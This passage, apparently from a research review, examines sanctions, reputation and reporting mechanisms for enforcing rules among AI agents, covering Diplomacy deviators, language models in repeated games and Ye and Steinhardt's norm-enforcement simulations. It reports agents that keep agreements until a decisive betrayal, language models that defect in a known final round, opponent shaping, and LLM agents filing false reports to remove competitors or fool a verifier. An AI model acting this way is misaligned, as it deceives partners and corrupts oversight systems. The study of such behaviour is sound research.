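for the rest of the game. $V_i(s')$ and $V_j(s')$ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning from the next position, $s'$. The experiments used $\alpha=1$, which makes this the same objective as the boycott reward with one defector and a ratio of 1.

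This punishment differs from the boycott in the orchard in two ways. First, only the wronged partner retaliates, so a deviator can keep dealing with players it has not yet cheated. Second, an agent cheated by several partners subtracts the sum of their chances of winning, not the average, so a second deviator does not reduce the penalty on the first.

### What sanctions did to the deviators

Kramár and colleagues tested every mix from one deviator to six, with 10,000 games for each. Among Baseline Negotiators, even Simple Deviators had a clear advantage, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the agents they cheated. If a lone deviator wins three times as often as each of its six opponents, it wins a third of all games instead of a seventh.

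Refusing further agreements cut the Conditional Deviators' advantage substantially, and in some mixes of agents the Binary Negotiators won more often than the deviators. Sanctioning worked better, and when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioners.

These figures compare agents within the same game, whereas deterrence depends on what an agent would gain by changing its own behaviour. In Diplomacy, the first comparison largely determines the second, because one player's win is everyone else's loss and the seven win rates must average one seventh. Suppose that three deviators win less often than the four sanctioners, and so less than a seventh of the time each. If one of them became a sanctioner, the five sanctioners would each win more than a seventh of the time against the two remaining deviators, so the agent would gain by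 switching.

Four sanctioners out of seven is 57 per cent, well below the 77 to 80 per cent estimated for the ten-agent orchard. The undiluted penalty may explain part of the gap. Another part may arise because the other players gain whatever chance of winning a deviator loses, so a sanctioner recovers some of what it loses by sanctioning. In the orchard, by contrast, the boycott reduced the total harvest.

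### A deviator that picks its moment

The Conditional Deviator is a poor test of how well sanctions deter, because it breaks agreements for the slightest immediate gain and so provokes retaliation early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every agreement until conditions favour a breach. It considers two quantities:

$$\phi=V_i(\text{break})-V_i(\text{keep})\qquad\qquad \psi=\min\big(V_{j^*},\ 1-V_i-V_{j^*}\big)$$

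The first, $\phi$, is how much the breach would immediately raise its chance of winning. The second, $\psi$, measures the threat of retaliation. Here $j^*$ is the strongest partner with which it has an agreement, and the estimates in $\psi$ are for the position after the breach.

$\psi$ is small when even the strongest partner is weak, with perhaps a 5 per cent chance of winning. It is also small when the partner is so strong that it is already the deviator's main rival. If the partner has a 60 per cent chance and the deviator 35, everyone else shares the remaining 5 per cent, and $\psi$ is 0.05. That partner would be trying to stop the deviator anyway, so a breach makes little difference.

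The Learned Deviator breaks its first agreement when $\phi$ rises above one threshold while $\psi$ is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying a grid of values against six Sanctioning Agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair. The best pairs gave these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
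| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Wins compared with a sanctioner | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Average turn of a breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions thus removed nearly all of the breaches and the profit. An advantage of 1.7 per cent means that the deviator wins about 14.5 per cent of games instead of 14.3. The true advantage may be even smaller, because picking the best result from a grid tends to overstate it. With 40,000 games, sampling error in the 1.7 per cent figure is also close to 3 percentage points either way.

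The deviator's success in games where it broke an agreement is weak evidence that breaking agreements helps it win. It waits until its opponents can do little against it, so it was probably already ahead in many of those games.

The deviator broke agreements when the others had become too weak to punish it, or had no reason to treat it worse than they already did. It was not simply waiting for the last turn, since on average 17 to 19 turns remained after a breach. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes follow the same strategy, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, lists this as a hazard called "last-mile betrayal".

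The sanctioners made agreements as if their partners would keep them and responded only after a breach. But they had the same kind of networks as the deviator, so they could have estimated $\phi$ and $\psi$ from its position and refused an agreement it would soon have good reason to break.

### Why the sanctioners are only near an equilibrium

A near-equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium in allowing an agent a small gain, $\varepsilon$, from changing its strategy alone:

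$$f_i(x_i^*,x_{-i}^*)\ \geq\ f_i(x_i,x_{-i}^*)-\varepsilon$$

If a population of Sanctioning Agents faces only Learned Deviators of the kind tested, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.002, measured as a chance of winning. The true figure could be larger, because the search covered only two thresholds and an agent free to learn any policy might find better opportunities.

Even a small gain matters if the agents keep learning. Sanctioning Agents could learn to break agreements late in the game themselves. As breaches became more common, agents would give up more to punish them, and some might leave the punishing to others. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that cooperation could gradually erode in this way. They suggest having the same agents meet over many games, or keeping records of reputation. Either would extend the threat of retaliation beyond the end of a game,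 which is where it stopped in the experiments.

Such erosion may be hard to see. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) simulates parties that learn when to veto one another's proposals as a punishment. In one setting, after 100 disputes, 18.6 per cent of the learned punishment responses called for a veto, compared with 38.8 per cent in matched controls. Yet the parties appeared to reach consensus equally often in both groups, 83.6 per cent of the time. The decline is a possibility rather than a general rule, since it hardly appeared in the other settings highlighted and largely vanished when the learners started with more optimistic estimates.

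### When punishment comes too late

When players know which round is the last, the threat of exclusion can fail throughout the game, as it largely did for the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment.

A boycott built into an agent's reward avoids this problem. The compliant agents in the orchard obstruct a flagged agent even near the end of an episode, because the reward for this does not depend on future cooperation. Defecting can still be worthwhile at the very end, when the punishment has too little time to outweigh the gain.

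In the orchard, that period could be short. Under the quota, a defector gains about 0.079 apples a step compared with complying before a boycott, and loses about 0.093 a step once it faces a boycotting ratio of 1. If the boycott took 20 steps to become effective and these rates held throughout, an agent could gain by starting to defect in the last 37 steps, but by at most 1.6 apples out of nearly 1,000.

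In other settings, one late breach can decide the outcome. In *Vote-Left*, Knight (2026) works out exactly when this happens in the television game The Traitors. A few Traitors, who know one another, hide among a majority of Faithful players. Each day, all players vote to banish someone, and each night the Traitors remove one of the Faithful. The Traitors win once they make up half of the group.

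Traitors can gain by secretly concentrating their votes on a Faithful player. Knight's rule makes this visible by having everyone vote for the next player in an agreed order, so that each player receives one vote and a random draw decides who leaves. Anyone who votes differently has publicly broken the rule, and the others banish that player the next day.

The punishment works as long as the group has more than $2m+2$ players, where $m$ is the number of Traitors. In a group of seven with two Traitors, if the Traitors break the rule to banish a Faithful player and then remove another overnight, three Faithful remain to outvote them. In a group of six, the same moves leave two Faithful and two Traitors, and the Traitors win before the next vote.

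Knight solves this by dropping the rule at that point. The Faithful then vote at random, so their votes may outweigh the Traitors'. The table shows how often the Faithful win in a game with 22 players and three Traitors.

| How the players vote | Faithful win |
|---|---|
| Random throughout; Traitors coordinate their votes | 5.5% |
| Fixed order throughout; Traitors coordinate near the end | 13.6% |
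| Fixed order, then random near the end; Traitors coordinate near the end | 22.4% |
| Random throughout; Traitors never coordinate | 24.8% |

The Faithful would therefore lose much of what the rule had gained them if they kept it after its threat had expired. Knight proves that nobody gains by being the first to break the rule while punishment is still possible, even though the players know the threat will expire. With one Traitor, the whole plan is an equilibrium, but with several, the best play for the Faithful near the end is an open question.

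### Language models and a known last round

Some language models time their defections without being trained to. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play repeated games, including ten-round cooperation games in which the models could see the number of rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent through the ninth, but never in the tenth. In its written reasoning, the model often mentioned trust and reputation until the last round, when it wrote about strategy and defection instead.

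Other models behaved quite differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. The behaviour of a company's earlier model also does not predict that of its later ones. Overall cooperation rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Less capable models may fail to exploit the ending. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that a model with 32 billion parameters almost always contributed its usual amount in an announced final round.

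Good conduct in the early rounds is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will act in the last one. Hiding when the game will end may help. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know when a prisoner's dilemma would end kept cooperating 89 to 95 per cent of the time through round 15. In theory, the chance of another round works like the discount factor. With the payoffs used earlier, a 40 per cent chance is enough to deter cheating if exclusion is immediate and permanent. But hiding the end would not have stopped the Learned Deviator, because it responded to its opponents' weakness rather than to the game's end date.

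Language models have also played Diplomacy, negotiating in ordinary language. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35 per cent, and Kimi-K2 the largest, 51 per cent. The four models broke 66 to 76 per cent of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral.

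Sanctions are only one of several differences that could explain the striking contrast with the Learned Deviator's 0.2 per cent. Duffy and colleagues did not build any response to broken promises into the other players. They also counted failures to act as breaches, and the models they tested issued invalid orders 6 to 14 per cent of the time, so some broken promises may have been mistakes. They used another language model to identify promises and classify them as kept or broken.

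Without such a built-in response, models may not punish at all. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the game that rewards peace, the language models of the time kept trusting aggressors, and a single defector could exploit the rest.

### Agents that steer one another's learning

Kramár and colleagues' sanctioners respond in a fixed way. The Learned Deviator found its opportunities because this made them predictable. However, a deviator cannot teach them to stop punishing, as it could with agents that adjust their punishments to the results, such as Tang and colleagues'.

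In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) show how much an agent can gain by steering an opponent's learning. They trained pairs of agents built on a small language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both agents learned in the usual way, they ended up defecting and each received 1 point a round.

The researchers then changed how one agent, the shaper, learned. Its opponent still updated its behaviour after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, based on its total reward across all five, so it could learn how its conduct in one episode changed the opponent's behaviour in the next. The shaper ended up earning 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10, although the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep the opponent cooperating,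 then gradually cooperated less.

A defector might use the same method on boycotters that keep learning, and compliant agents could use it on the defector. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, every run ended in cooperation and the opponent received 2.86 points a round. Boycotters trained this way would choose actions to influence the defector's later behaviour, whereas the boycott reward in the orchard counts only what the defector collects at each step.

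If both sides can steer each other, they may end up cooperating. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. It did not know which it faced, so it had to work out its opponent's strategy during play and adapt.

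This adaptability made the agents exploitable. When the researchers froze one and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unequal terms. But when two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained on the full mix of opponents also learned to cooperate, with no built-in rule or penalty. Agents that met only other learners, or that knew from the start whom they faced, ended up defecting.

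These experiments involved only two players, so each agent put all its pressure on the one opponent that could respond to it. In a larger group, a defector would have to influence several boycotters at once, and each boycotter could leave it to the others to influence the defector.

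## False accusations and rules not worth enforcing

Instead of trying to influence every boycotter, a defector might redirect the boycott at another agent. Earlier sections treated the boycott of an innocent agent as an honest detection error. Where agents can accuse one another, they may also lie, because they can use a boycott against a competitor just as effectively as against a defector.

The temptation is greatest when one agent's loss is another's gain. Suppose that 16 equally popular advertisers share 64 votes a round, or four each. If one of them gets a rival removed, the remaining 15 receive about 4.27 votes each, a gain of nearly 7 per cent. Let $s$ be the chance that a false accusation succeeds, $G$ the accuser's gain if it does, and $F$ the accuser's loss if it fails. Accusing an innocent rival is worthwhile when

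$$sG>(1-s)F$$

If a failed accusation costs nothing ($F=0$), any chance of success is enough.

A defector in the orchard would have a further motive to make false accusations, because a second target divides the boycotters' effort. In the ten-agent experiment, the first defector gained about 197 apples an episode from the presence of a second. A defector might gain as much by getting a compliant agent flagged. Sun and colleagues' agents cannot do this, because a shared detector assigns the labels and the agents make no accusations.

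### Agents that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt gave language-model agents the power to accuse one another in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. They used three settings:

- Social media: 16, 32 or 64 agents write posts to advertise products. Each of 64 simulated users votes for one post or abstains, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it receives.
- Chatbots: the same numbers of agents compete in pairs to answer a user's request. Five simulated users vote on each pair of answers, and the winner receives 1 point.
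- Fishery: 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 fish a round, and the fishery closes for good if fewer than 100 remain.

The researchers gave the agents written rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and the FAO's code for responsible fishing. Any agent could report any other, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing more. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds.

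Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. In some simulations, these were copies of the model Qwen3-Next that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on harmful advice and insecure code, both unrelated to advertising or fishing. In others, Ye and Steinhardt used one of three prompts to make the agents behave badly. The mildest was an instruction to win at all costs, the second was a hint that the agent could use enforcement to eliminate competitors, and the third was an explicit instruction to eliminate them by filing reports.

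Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removed its target. With fine-tuned bad actors, reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the social-media and chatbot settings. The bad actors broke the rules more often, and a much larger share of their reports were false, although nobody had trained them to misuse reports. Some stated their motive in their written reasoning. One planned to report a rival because the rival's post about a speaker might draw customers away.

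In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports, and the mechanism removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt explain that these agents report whoever reduces their own payoff. A rule-abiding advertiser can take as many votes from a rival as a dishonest one, so either is worth removing. In the fishery, agents that over-harvest do the most damage to everyone else. The stock regrows by at most 225 fish a round, which allows 20 agents about 11 fish each, so removing an agent that takes 100 saves far more fish than removing one that takes 11.

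Agents with the prompts did not make this distinction. Even the mildest prompt led to so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

False reports did not become rarer in larger groups, although each survivor gains much less from the removal of one of 64 competitors than from the removal of one of 16. The inequality predicts this when agents lose nothing by reporting, because any gain then makes a false report worthwhile. But Ye and Steinhardt point out that the models may be unable to adjust their strategy to the amount of competition.

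Two features of the experiment may have inflated the number of false reports. Ye and Steinhardt used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to judge who had broken the rules, and it missed 20 to 24 per cent of the violators that a more thorough judge identified. An accurate report about one of the violators it missed would count as false. Also, in the chatbot setting, a single sentence in the instructions told agents to think about both their place on the leaderboard and whether to report their last opponent. These features affected both good and bad agents, so they probably do not explain the difference between the two groups.

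### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

1. Naive: any report removes its target.
2. Checked: a very small language model, the verifier, reads the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's reason. The system removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
3. Backfire: the same check takes place, but the system removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
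4. RepVote: each agent has a reputation as a reporter, and reports from agents with a poor reputation count for less.
5. EscRepVote: the same as RepVote, except that each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the one before.

Checking lowers an accuser's chance of success, $s$, but leaves the loss from a failed report, $F$, at zero, so an agent whose report fails can try again in the next round. Under backfire, $F$ is all of the accuser's future reward. Among 16 equal competitors, the gain from a successful false report, $G$, is only one fifteenth of that, so a false report is worthwhile only if the verifier has at least a 94 per cent chance of accepting it.

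The same incentives also discourage honest reports. An agent that reports a real violation gains only a fifteenth of its future reward if the violator is removed, and loses all its future reward if the verifier mistakenly disagrees. A self-interested agent would keep quiet unless it was at least 94 per cent sure the verifier would agree.

The agents in the experiment had little basis for such calculations. Their instructions on reporting mentioned only that the target might be banned, and they did not learn whose reports the verifier had rejected. The mechanisms therefore probably worked by removing or ignoring false accusers, not by deterring them.

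### How a reputation rises and falls

In the last two mechanisms, an agent's reputation, $\rho$, depends on the number of its reports that the verifier has upheld, $v$, and the number that it has rejected, $f$:

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+\phi(f)}$$

A new agent starts at 2/3. The function $\phi$ sets the penalty for false reports. Ye and Steinhardt analysed three versions:

$$\text{equal weight: } f\qquad \text{fixed penalty: } 3f\qquad \text{escalating penalty: } 3(1+2+\cdots+f)=\tfrac{3}{2}f(f+1)$$

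RepVote uses the first and EscRepVote the third. The second helps to explain why the penalty has to escalate.

When an agent files a report, the system adds the agent's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. Once the score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the target. The system then adjusts the reputations of everyone who reported the target according to the verdict and resets the score to zero. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent whose reputation has fallen to 1/3 needs a second report.

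The table shows the reputation of an agent that files two true reports for every false one. After four true reports and two false ones, for example, its reputation is 6/9 with equal weights and 6/16 with the escalating penalty.

| True reports | False reports | Equal weight | Fixed penalty | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
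| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

With equal weights, the agent can go on like this forever and keep the standing of a newcomer. Ye and Steinhardt call this laundering. With a fixed penalty, the agent needs more true reports to offset each false one, but that number never grows, so laundering is still possible. To keep a reputation of at least 2/3, an agent with $f$ false reports needs $2f$ true ones with equal weights, $6f$ with the fixed penalty and $3f(f+1)$ with the escalating one. Out of 300 reports, it could therefore file up to 100, 42 or 9 false ones, respectively.

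Escalation eventually damages the reputations of honest agents too. Suppose the verifier rejects 5 per cent of a sincere agent's reports, because either the agent or the verifier makes a mistake. By the 120th report, 114 have been accepted and 6 rejected, and the agent's reputation has dropped below 2/3. It keeps falling towards zero, as it does for any agent with an error rate above zero. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a permanent system would have to stop counting old errors.

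An agent that can rejoin under a new name escapes the penalty, because newcomers start at 2/3. An agent that keeps its name after two false reports needs 18 true ones to return to that level. These simulations had a fixed population, so no agent could rejoin.

### How the mechanisms compared

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how well it removed agents that had broken a rule without removing agents that had not. Random removal scores 1, and higher scores are better. The table gives averages over eight runs.

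| Setting and type of bad actor | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hinted at abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
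| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hinted at abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hinted at abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

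EscRepVote came first in four of the 12 settings, second in seven, and third by a hundredth of a point in one. It also needed less checking than the Checked mechanism in eight settings, because reports from discredited agents often triggered no check.

Backfire performed best in five settings, all with bad actors whose prompts hinted at abuse or demanded it. Such agents file so many false reports that they soon get themselves removed. But Backfire also removes good agents for honest mistakes, and with fine-tuned chatbots it did worse than random removal. EscRepVote responds to a false report only by reducing the weight of that agent's later reports, and the agent stays until someone else reports it for a real violation. EscRepVote would be safer for someone who doesn't know what kind of bad actors to expect.

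The scores measure how selective the removals were, not how many violators a mechanism caught. A mechanism that steadily removed violators at five times the rate it removed other agents would score 5 even if it caught only a tenth of the violators. Small differences between scores also mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote again with four runs instead of eight, its score with fine-tuned social-media agents rose from 2.76 to 3.40, a larger change than many of the gaps in the table.

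### What a boycott lacks

Every mechanism except the naive one relies on a central verifier, and all five rely on a platform that can remove agents. An agent that learned to write posts that fooled the verifier could break the rules safely and ruin the reputations of agents that reported it truthfully. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test such attacks. Their analysis of reputations assumes a single agent with a constant share of false reports, so it does not cover agents that adapt or conspire.

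A fully decentralised boycott has no such verifier. This does not matter when a violation is visible, because agents that can count a neighbour's apples do not need a report. When a violation is hidden, each agent would have to judge accusations itself and keep its own record of who had made false ones. Agents with different records might then boycott different targets. Signed records of each interaction, like those in Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues' network, would help when the violation is a broken agreement, but not when agents disagree about what the rule requires.

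The shared detector in the orchard avoids such disagreements because it is a central component. Anyone who could tamper with it would control which agents the whole group boycotted.

### Defectors that punish compliant agents

Defectors can also punish compliant agents directly, in retaliation or without provocation. Biologists call this antisocial punishment. According to *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012), researchers have found it in every present-day human culture they have studied. Dasgupta and Musolesi's learning agents also punished cooperators in some conditions.

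The public goods game from the discussion of Tang and colleagues shows how it undermines enforcement. With the numbers used there, a player gains 0.4 by keeping its money. Suppose that $m$ of the other players fine anyone who keeps it, and $a$ of them fine anyone who contributes. If every fine is $\delta$, contributing is the better choice when

$$(m-a)\,\delta>0.4$$

If each punisher imposes a fine of 0.3, two punishers are enough to deter free-riding when nobody opposes them. One player that fines contributors cancels out one punisher's fine, and the remaining 0.3 is too small to deter anyone.

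Evolutionary models give similar results. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* varies group size and how often individuals move between groups, and finds that antisocial punishment can prevent cooperation under a range of conditions. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews a public goods game that players may sit out. Allowing antisocial punishment in that game reduced cooperation to about the same level as having no punishment.

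*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) gives a more hopeful result in a spatial model. Some defectors give up part of their own payoff to punish cooperators, and others punish nobody. Those that punish nobody form a layer around the cooperators that punish, shielding them from the defectors that punish cooperators. Free riding can thus weaken the punishment of cooperators as well as the punishment of defectors. But this protection depends on who is next to whom, so it may not hold in the orchard, where agents move about.

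### Punishment can enforce almost any rule

The inequality above does not require $m$ to be larger than $a$, so a boycott enforces whatever rule the boycotters hold, good or bad. If most players fine contributors, for example, the same mechanism makes everyone keep their money.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, made this point in general form. In one of their models, punishers also punish those who fail to punish, much like the players in Axelrod's metanorms game. This makes punishment stable whatever behaviour the punishers demand.

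A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose that all $n$ members of a group follow a rule, and that each of them takes $P$ from anyone who breaks it or fails to punish a breach. If following the rule costs $c$, a member does worse by breaking it when

$$(n-1)P>c$$

This condition does not depend on how the rule affects the rest of the group. For example, with five agents and $P=1$, suppose each agent that follows the rule loses 3 and also lowers every other agent's payoff by 2. When everyone follows it, each agent loses 3 from its own compliance and 8 from the others', or 11 in all. Yet an agent that stopped following it would save 3 and lose 4 in punishment. An agent that did not punish a breach would lose 3 to the other punishers, so it also punishes as long as doing so lowers its payoff by less than 3.

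Sun and colleagues' goal has the same gap. It requires that no agent gain by breaking the regulations, but it doesn't restrict what the regulations can be. Suppose eight of ten agents adopted a rule that the other two must stay out of the best half of the orchard. The eight would be "compliant", and the other two would be "defectors" if they entered. A boycott could enforce this rule in the same way as the quota.

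Real groups enforce harmful rules. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, had people play a public goods game in which each contribution lowered both the contributor's payoff and the group's. People contributed more when they could punish one another, which left the group worse off. In a second experiment, most participants considered it socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not punishment was available. They may have brought this norm from situations where contributing helps. Learning agents can also settle on unhelpful rules, such as one favoring blue berries, which none of Vinitsky and colleagues' agents preferred.

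### Where good rules would have to come from

One reply is that members can leave a group whose rules make them worse off. Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, modelled a large population in which each person can contribute to a common project, contribute and punish, defect, or stay out. Contributing costs $c$, and if all participants contribute, each receives $b$. Those who stay out receive a fixed payoff $w$. Punishers penalize defectors and, less severely, contributors who do not punish.

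If everyone is a punisher, the population can withstand a small share $\epsilon$ of defectors when

$$\epsilon<\frac{P-c}{P+k}$$

Here $P$ is the full penalty and $k$ the cost of punishing. With $P=2$, $k=1$ and $c=1$, the limit is one third. The benefit $b$ is missing from this condition too, just as Boyd and Richerson's result would suggest. It matters only because people can stay out, which they will do unless

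$$b-c>w$$

When this holds and the penalty exceeds the cost of contributing, a population of punishers is the only stable outcome. Fowler concludes that punishment can sustain only rules that leave participants better off than non-participants.

How well the option to leave protects members from a bad rule depends on what they could get elsewhere. A rule that took nearly everything from them would still survive if they would get even less by leaving. Fowler's punishers also ignore people who stay out, but a real group might punish people for leaving. The agents in the orchard have nowhere else to go, and a fishing fleet may depend on a single lake.

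Another reply is that competition between groups weeds out bad rules. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* reviews the view that punishment keeps behaviour uniform within each group, and that groups with more beneficial rules then outcompete the others. On this view the competition, rather than the punishment, determines which rules last, and it needs many separate groups, lasting differences between them and enough time for some to fail. A single population of agents that share one environment provides none of these.

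Some researchers doubt that people enforce rules as indiscriminately as Boyd and Richerson's model assumes. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether people punish cooperators for not punishing, and calls the "anything and everything" conclusion premature. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested whether people punish to uphold group norms or to get more out of their own cooperative relationships. Where the two theories made different predictions, people's behaviour matched the second. This is somewhat reassuring about people, but not about agents with the boycott reward, because they obstruct whomever the detector flags.

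Designers of such agents therefore have to choose the rules some other way. Ye and Steinhardt took their rules from existing policies, and Sun and colleagues assumed the regulations were given. Agents or their owners could also vote, though a majority might vote for the rule that keeps two agents out of the best half of the orchard.

A more demanding test would compare every agent's return with and without the rule before anyone enforced it. The ten-agent quota experiment shows that the two free agents were worse off when they kept the quota, but it doesn't show how much the other eight gained as a result.
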